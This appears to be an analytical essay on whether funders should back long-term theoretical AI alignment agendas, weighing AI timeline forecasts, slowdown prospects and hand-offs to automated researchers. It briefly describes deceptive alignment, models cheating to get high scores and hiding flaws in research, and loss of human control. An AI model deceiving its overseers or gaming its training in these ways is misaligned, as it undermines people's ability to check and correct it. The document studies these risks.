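Kosoy set out her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018. She wants mathematical guarantees that a learning system will serve its user's goals. Such guarantees often assume that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the world exactly, which is unrealistic for a computer much smaller than the world. In infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alex Appel, a hypothesis can leave parts of the world unspecified because it is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent chooses the action with the best expected result under the least favourable distribution in the set.

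Agents of this kind can easily contradict themselves when they learn something. Suppose a bag contains one red ball and two others, each of which may be black or yellow. Someone draws a ball, and the agent wins a prize if the ball is yellow or matches the colour it has bet on, red or black. Before the draw, a bet on black wins with probability 2/3 whatever the mix, while a bet on red wins with probability only 1/3 in the worst case, so the agent plans to bet on black.

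Then the agent hears that the ball is not yellow. If it updates each distribution separately, the worst-case chance is 1/3 for red and zero for black, so it abandons its plan, even though it had already allowed for this news. Kosoy and Appel's rule avoids this by also counting what the agent would have won if the ball had been yellow, which is (2 − *k*)/3 with *k* black balls. Adding this to *k*/3 for black gives 2/3 again. Adding it to 1/3 for red gives (3 − *k*)/3, which is 1/3 at worst, so the agent keeps to its plan.

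MIRI valued infra-Bayesianism in 2020 mainly because it seemed applicable to many problems, including several from agent foundations. A wide range of possible uses is a reason to continue the research for a while, but it isn't a result. Kosoy and Appel also published a paper on a related subject in the *Journal of Applied Logics* that year. Journal referees can confirm that a theorem is new and correct, but they have no reason to ask whether it will make an AI system safer.

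Wentworth's work on natural abstractions addresses a different worry, that an AI system might think in concepts with no human equivalent. He conjectures that very different minds will arrive at many of the same high-level concepts, because the world makes some summaries more useful than others. If he is right, people could point to something they care about and expect the system to have a matching concept. He began a project to test the idea in 2021.

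Suppose two observers study a system with two parts, such as two long series of throws of the same loaded die. One observer's concept *A* captures everything the parts have in common, so once *A* is known, the parts are independent and neither gives any information about the other. The other observer's concept *B* can be worked out from either part alone. Once *A* is known, *B* must therefore be independent of itself, which is possible only if *A* determines *B*. If both concepts have both properties, each determines the other, so the observers share a concept even if they give it different names.

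In practice, these conditions hold only approximately. A series of throws gives only an estimate of how the die is loaded, and the argument becomes less useful as the errors in such estimates grow. It is an empirical question whether trained networks and people meet the conditions for concepts like honesty or harm. Early evidence would be hard to interpret, as it was when Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders found no single pattern for harmful intent.

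Reviews based only on the quality of the mathematics would probably not have stopped either agenda, whether after one year or later. Waiting is at least cheap, because this kind of theory needs little beyond salaries, though MIRI at its largest spent several million dollars a year.

### Groundwork, trained people and friendly judges

Defenders of patient funding can point to benefits that don't depend on an agenda reaching its goal, such as training people who go on to work on another agenda. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, mentored Mark Xu, who wrote about whether ordinary training produces deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only because it expects to benefit. *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, an older description of ARC, lists Xu as one of ARC's three researchers, and catching deceptive alignment is now one of ARC's main reasons for wanting better estimates.

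Such links are easy to overstate. Xu might have entered the field anyway, and Hubinger's research concerned systems trained by ordinary methods, not agent foundations. METR's later success is not evidence about ARC's theory. ARC once housed the group that became METR, which tests what AI systems can do, but Matolcsi says the two groups' work was completely separate and that they shared an organisation only for convenience.

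Matolcsi thinks there is a decent chance that ARC will produce a useful practical technique even if its main plan fails. He argues that in that case people should judge ARC by the standard they apply to researchers who never had a plan for solving alignment. That standard is fair to the researchers but too generous for funders to use. If the value of a grant for an ambitious theory lies in its by-products, the funder should compare it with grants that aim at them directly.

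Critics object that the people who judge these agendas are mostly those who believe in them. MIRI's leaders assessed their own unpublished work. Matolcsi reports that ARC's staff usually gave their plan a 10 to 20% chance of success, which he thought was much too high. People who expect an agenda to fail tend not to join it, or leave as he did, so those who remain are likely to be too hopeful on average.

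Yet the harshest judgments here also came from insiders. Soares wrote off his own project, and ARC supported Matolcsi's decision to publish his doubts. Insiders may be too slow to give up, but only they knew enough to explain what had gone wrong. An outside panel would need them to be candid, and they might not be if a bad report would end their pay.

The lack of an agreed test is a stronger objection, but it applies more to some agendas than to others. The table lists what a reviewer could ask of each agenda.

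| Agenda | Could be checked within about a year | Would take much longer |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agent foundations | Whether its definitions solve a problem that outsiders posed | Whether advanced AI systems resemble the agents in the theory |
| ARC since 2025 | Whether its estimates beat sampling on networks chosen in advance | Whether they can catch deception in the largest models |
| Kosoy's learning theory | Whether a guarantee survives realistic limits on computing power | Whether anyone can build a capable system that meets its assumptions |
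| Wentworth's natural abstractions | Whether separately trained networks share the predicted concepts | Whether those include the concepts that matter for safety |

Repeatedly failing a test in the middle column would be informative, especially if the researchers had predicted success, but passing one would not prove that an agenda can succeed.

### Four agendas and no comparison group

None of the four has reached its final goal, but that is weak evidence against patience. If one such agenda in ten eventually succeeds, a group of four will contain no success about 66% of the time. If three in ten succeed, the figure is still 24%. It is also too early to count the agendas still running as failures.

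The four agendas are not a random sample either, because they exclude agendas that ended after one short grant, some of which might have done better with five more years. A fair comparison would need to track what similar theorists did after their funding ended early. Citations would be a poor way to compare the two groups because novel work gains recognition slowly.

Case histories can still show how decisions came about. MIRI's history shows that researchers with flexible money sometimes stop their own work. ARC's researchers took several years to find a test they could fail. A short first grant would have ended the search too early, and a long grant with few demands would not have sped it up.

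Neither MIRI nor ARC worked under terms like those of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which followed a lenient first review with a more demanding one by outside scientists. Open Philanthropy could decline to renew a grant to either organisation, so neither had permanent security. But they had no published date by which people with no stake in the agenda would compare its results with a standard set in advance.

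Such a review would be harder to set up here than in biology, because few people understand any of these agendas well, and many of those who do have worked on one of them or on a rival. A funder could partly solve this by dividing the question. Mathematicians from outside the field can judge whether the theorems are difficult and new, and machine learning researchers can judge whether a predicted effect appears in real networks. People inside the field would still have to judge whether the whole approach matters for safety, but the funder could at least ask some who had decided not to work on it.

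## Whether short AI timelines undercut patient alignment funding

MIRI and the Alignment Research Center took years to learn that they should change course, and a theoretical agenda that starts today might need as long. Its funder therefore has to guess how much time is left before AI reaches a given level, such as automating AI research. Forecasts of that date are called AI timelines. If that level is a year or two away, a grant that needs eight years to produce results may be wasted however well the research goes.

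### What the forecasts predict

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for a scenario called AI 2027, forecasts when several levels of AI will arrive. One is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, because AI coding had improved faster than they expected. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) changed the group's dates only slightly. In it, Brendan Halstead gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

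The forecasts moved much further in November, after METR studied Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI.

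Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median forecast had been about 2030.

OpenAI's date is a target rather than a forecast. The company says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The latest date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey published in June 2026, before METR's report. That date is for artificial general intelligence (AGI) under a demanding definition, AI that outperforms most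 professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

| Source | What it predicts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
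| OpenAI | AI researcher that advances deep learning and alignment | Target of March 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AGI | Expert median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

These dates differ partly because they refer to different events, but the November forecasters and the surveyed experts clearly also disagree about the pace of progress. The November forecasts rest heavily on one report whose evidence outsiders can't check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that its index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real progress, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the figure could also be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

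Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the methods start from figures about Anthropic. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people who fear an AI takeover still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away, not a few months.

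In August, even the group's most aggressive model forecast gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration the group now infers from METR's report. A funder that had planned grants around the August dates would have had to revise its plans within three months, and might have to do so again.

### Results that come too late

The case against patience is that a result has no value if it arrives after the deadline. The deadline is the date after which new human research can no longer affect how advanced AI turns out, either because AI systems do all the research or because people have lost control of them. None of the forecasts is for exactly that date. The arrival of an automated coder is a poor substitute, since theorists could keep working after companies stopped employing programmers. The arrival of a superhuman AI researcher is a closer one.

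In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) writes that superintelligence could well arrive by early 2028 if nobody slows development, and that preventing a catastrophe may require a pause or sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months. He therefore urges people in AI safety to choose work that can produce results in that time. He mainly recommends that technical researchers outside AI companies measure AI progress and gather evidence of risk. He would still keep some people on alignment, especially the alignment of the first automated researchers.

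A deadline can make a short project worth more than a long one that would otherwise be better. In an invented example, a two-year project is worth 1 if it succeeds, with a 70% chance of success and an 80% chance of finishing before the deadline. Its expected value is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. An eight-year project is worth 3 if it succeeds, but has a 40% chance of success and only a 30% chance of finishing before the deadline, so its expected value is 3 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.36. Without the deadline, the expected values would be 0.70 for the two-year project and 1.20 for the eight-year one.

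This comparison ignores cost. If every year of work costs the same, the funder could run four two-year projects, worth 2.24 together, for the price of the eight-year one. The eight-year project would have to be worth about 19 instead of 3 to match them. AI timelines explain only part of that gap, because it would have to be worth 7 even with no deadline. The figures for single projects apply only if a funder has more money than promising projects, which may be true in a small field.

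### Allowing for slower forecasts

A funder can weigh several forecasts instead of treating one as certain. Suppose it considers two, again with invented numbers. In the fast forecast, the deadline probably falls within two years and almost certainly within eight. In the slow one, it probably falls after both projects end.

| Forecast | Chance that the deadline is after year 2 | Chance that it is after year 8 | Two-year project | Eight-year project |
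|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40% | 5% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Slow | 95% | 85% | 0.67 | 1.02 |
| Equal weight on both | 67.5% | 45% | 0.47 | 0.54 |

If the funder gives both forecasts equal weight, the eight-year project is the better choice, even though it is nearly worthless if AI arrives soon. It remains better as long as the slow forecast gets a weight of more than about 38%. If AI arrives soon, the two-year project scores only 0.22 higher than the eight-year project, because it often misses the deadline too. If AI arrives late, the eight-year project scores about 0.36 higher.

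Some people object that a result does more good if AI arrives soon, since few people are working on the problem now and the risk is greater. If results counted double in the fast forecast, the slow one would need a weight of about 55% instead of 38%. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) does not accept that short timelines clearly have more "leverage", its term for the impact an effort would have if a given timeline turned out to be right. It argues that funders should consider leverage alongside each timeline's probability. The paper is, by its own description, a rough research note, so it gives a reason to question the doubling but does not prove it wrong.

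Zvi would reject both a plan that needs more time than 2027 may allow and one that has no fallback if the crucial events don't happen in 2027. This is an argument against a funder spending everything on either kind of project. An abandoned agenda is also hard to restart. If theorists lose their grants because of a short-timeline forecast that turns out to be wrong, they may have taken other jobs by the time anyone notices the error.

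### What a slowdown would do

Both of the AI Futures Project's later forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. A funder that uses their dates as its deadline therefore assumes that no such slowdown will happen, which the forecasters don't claim.

A slowdown would help long projects most. In the two-project example, moving the deadline beyond year eight would raise the value of the eight-year project from 0.36 to 1.20, but the value of the two-year project only from 0.56 to 0.70. If the chance of such a slowdown were about 29%, both projects would be worth 0.60. A delay of only two years, even if it were certain, would still leave the two-year project ahead by 0.70 to 0.56, assuming the deadline was equally likely to fall at any time between years two and eight.

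Whether 29% is realistic depends mostly on politics. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept speeding up its own AI development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

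In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, 80,000 Hours thinks an AI bill in the Congress elected in November 2026 might win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which it expects to be very hard at current levels of concern. A pause of a year or two therefore seems considerably more likely than one long enough to finish an eight-year project.

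Campaigning for a slowdown also costs money that could pay for alignment research. Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, debated how to divide it and moved closer to agreement. The two efforts partly support each other, since extra time is more useful if researchers are ready to use it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues for slowing down now, and the introduction to his lectures describes his work at the Alignment Research Center as a backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail. He has chosen to work on theory even though he expects much faster AI progress within a year or two.

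### Handing over unfinished work

Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that an unfinished project can still be valuable, contrary to what the argument against patience assumes. Once AI systems can do research, people can direct them towards an agenda only if they have described it well enough. Otherwise, they have to trust the AI's judgment about what matters. An agenda that humans could not finish for decades might therefore still be useful as instructions for AI systems. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations, and less to interpretability, which could be useful sooner.

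In the two-project example, the deadline has a 50% chance of falling between years two and eight. If half of the eight-year project's expected value of 1.2 survives a hand-off in those cases, that adds 1.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30. The project's total rises from 0.36 to 0.66, above the two-year project's 0.56. The eight-year project stays ahead as long as more than a third of its value survives the hand-off.

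Nesov says the argument doesn't depend on long timelines being likely. The example partly supports this. In the fast forecast, a hand-off that saves half the value raises the eight-year project from 0.06 to 0.27, almost level with the two-year project's 0.28. The hand-off doesn't help more because the deadline usually falls before year two, and the example assumes the project has nothing worth handing over until then. An agenda already running for several years might have something to hand over sooner.

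Nobody knows what share of the value would survive. Charbel-Raphaël, replying to Nesov, guessed that short timelines make this kind of research about ten times less useful. If only a tenth of the value survived, the eight-year project would be worth 0.42 and lose the comparison. He also suspected researchers of looking for reasons to continue what they were already doing, and warned that a flawed theory could lead future AI researchers in the wrong direction. That worry is serious for agendas with untested basic assumptions, since an AI told to complete a theory may do so without checking whether the theory is relevant.

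A hand-off also requires someone with powerful AI to want to pursue the agenda. In a 2025 reply to Nesov, Jurkovic argued that AI companies' leaders would have to respect a line of research before they let their AI pursue it, so theorists should work on their credibility. John Wentworth disagreed because he expected companies to keep selling access to nearly their best models, which would let outside researchers pursue any agenda they liked. Lucas Teixeira answered that companies would keep most of their computing power for their own research, and Thane Ruthenis replied that even a 90-day lead could become enormous once progress accelerated.

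Events have since given Ruthenis and Teixeira some support. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's acceleration comes from models the company has not released. Theorists limited to public models may therefore be working with weaker AI than the companies have, although the companies may release those models soon.

An agenda can't be handed over if it exists mainly in its leaders' heads, as the Alignment Research Center's did when Matolcsi tried to write it up. A funder that relies on the hand-off argument should pay for clear statements of the problem throughout the grant, not only for a final report. Another commenter on Nesov's essay thought the most valuable things to prepare were a way to verify the approach and evidence about whether it could work. That favours agendas in which researchers can do the hardest part first, which Steinhardt recommends for other reasons.

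Finally, there has to be enough time between the arrival of capable AI researchers and the loss of human control. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the date of full automation from what happens afterwards. He updated strongly towards earlier automation, but only moderately towards progress then accelerating all the way to superintelligence. If it did, AI researchers might have only months to complete a theory, while other AI systems made the models it was meant for obsolete. David Manheim, who agreed with Nesov, thought the gap might be long, and that aligning the first human-level systems would not necessarily solve the problem for much more capable ones. A long gap would leave time for theory about those later systems to be useful.

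### What automated researchers have done so far

If AI can do alignment research without groundwork from people, there is little reason to fund that groundwork. Anthropic has published two studies that bear on this. In the first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and did better than human researchers.

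In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave automated researchers ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each one, the automated researchers repeatedly devised further training for a model and tested the result on public benchmarks, while trying to preserve the model's general abilities.

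The automated researchers found fixes for all ten. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the researchers had not seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones they had used. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of what it calls the deception safety gap, compared with 20% for human researchers.

The results are impressive, but they come from the company that makes the models. All ten problems also had public benchmarks already, so the automated researchers could quickly find out whether an idea had worked. Kosoy and Wentworth have no benchmark for their theories, and the Alignment Research Center's benchmark does not test whether a model is deceptive. The study therefore shows that AI can make progress on alignment problems that people have already turned into tests, but it provides little evidence that AI could decide which tests to set.

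Short AI timelines may even hurt short projects more than long ones. A two-year project with clear measures of success is the kind of work AI is most likely to finish first. If AI had a 50% chance of producing the same result before the project ended, the project's value would fall from 0.56 to 0.28, below the eight-year project's 0.36. This comparison holds only if AI doesn't also reach the eight-year project's result first, which is less certain over eight years than over two. In his reply to Nesov, Jurkovic suggested postponing projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering cheap.

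AI could also help people finish long projects sooner. METR found that Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant. If such assistance shortened the eight-year project to five years, the project would finish before the deadline in 55% of cases and be worth 0.66 without any hand-off. However, METR's estimate covers well-defined tasks that are easy to check, so it is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up theory. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times faster, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence.

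Another reply to Nesov is that people may be unable to check research done by AI. Christiano argues that current training leads models to pursue high scores and that they increasingly cheat to get them, sometimes more cleverly after developers penalise it. Such a model could complete a theory with a convincing argument that contains a hidden flaw.

This lowers the value of a hand-off, but it gives people a reason to do some of the groundwork themselves. Suppose AIs propose ten solutions, of which one is sound, and human reviewers accept 90% of sound proposals and 20% of unsound ones. On average, they accept 0.9 sound solutions and 1.8 unsound ones, so only a third of what they accept is sound. If earlier theoretical work gave them a test that cut the share of unsound proposals they accept to 5%, two thirds would be sound. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a funder should value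 an agenda's tests and definitions at least as highly as its partial results.

### Tolerating failure within a short term

Short timelines are an argument against long projects, but not against tolerating failure. HHMI and similar funders combine the two, but a funder could give a researcher one year of money, promise not to cut it if her first idea fails, and let her start on another. In Ederer and Manso's lemonade-stand game, a similar promise affected people's choices within about an hour.

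In Manso's model, the benefit of exploring depends on the number of attempts, not the number of years. Using the earlier example's formula, 0.12*T* − 0.22, someone with two years left would gain 0.26 successes by exploring if each attempt took six months, but only 0.02 if each took a year. A funder that expects a deadline should therefore look for researchers who can test their most doubtful assumption quickly. Christiano's agenda is attractive for this reason. The whole agenda may need much longer, but he estimates that if it fails, it has a good chance of failing visibly within 6 to 12 months.

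A deadline weakens the delayed reward that Manso recommends. In the same example, the first-period loss of 0.10 is worth taking for the second-period gain of 0.12 only if the second period has at least an 83% chance of happening after the first ends. With the deadline in the two-project example, that chance is about 79% with two-year periods and 95% with six-month periods. A researcher who expects the world to change before her reward arrives will prefer safe work even if her funder intends to keep its promise.

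Funders can also make the length of a grant depend on events outside the project. A theorist might receive a five-year grant that the funder could end early, with several months' notice, if AI reached a level of capability named at the start. Poor early results could not end the grant, so she would not need to produce low-risk results to protect it. The funder would have to choose the level carefully, since companies may keep their best models private and outsiders may be unable to tell when AI has reached it.

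None of this justifies funding a project that needs three uninterrupted years before anyone can learn anything from it. Dividing the money into one-year grants would only add reviews with no results to assess. A funder who backs such a project has to believe that the deadline is probably further off than the November forecasts suggest, or that someone will be able to use the work half-finished.
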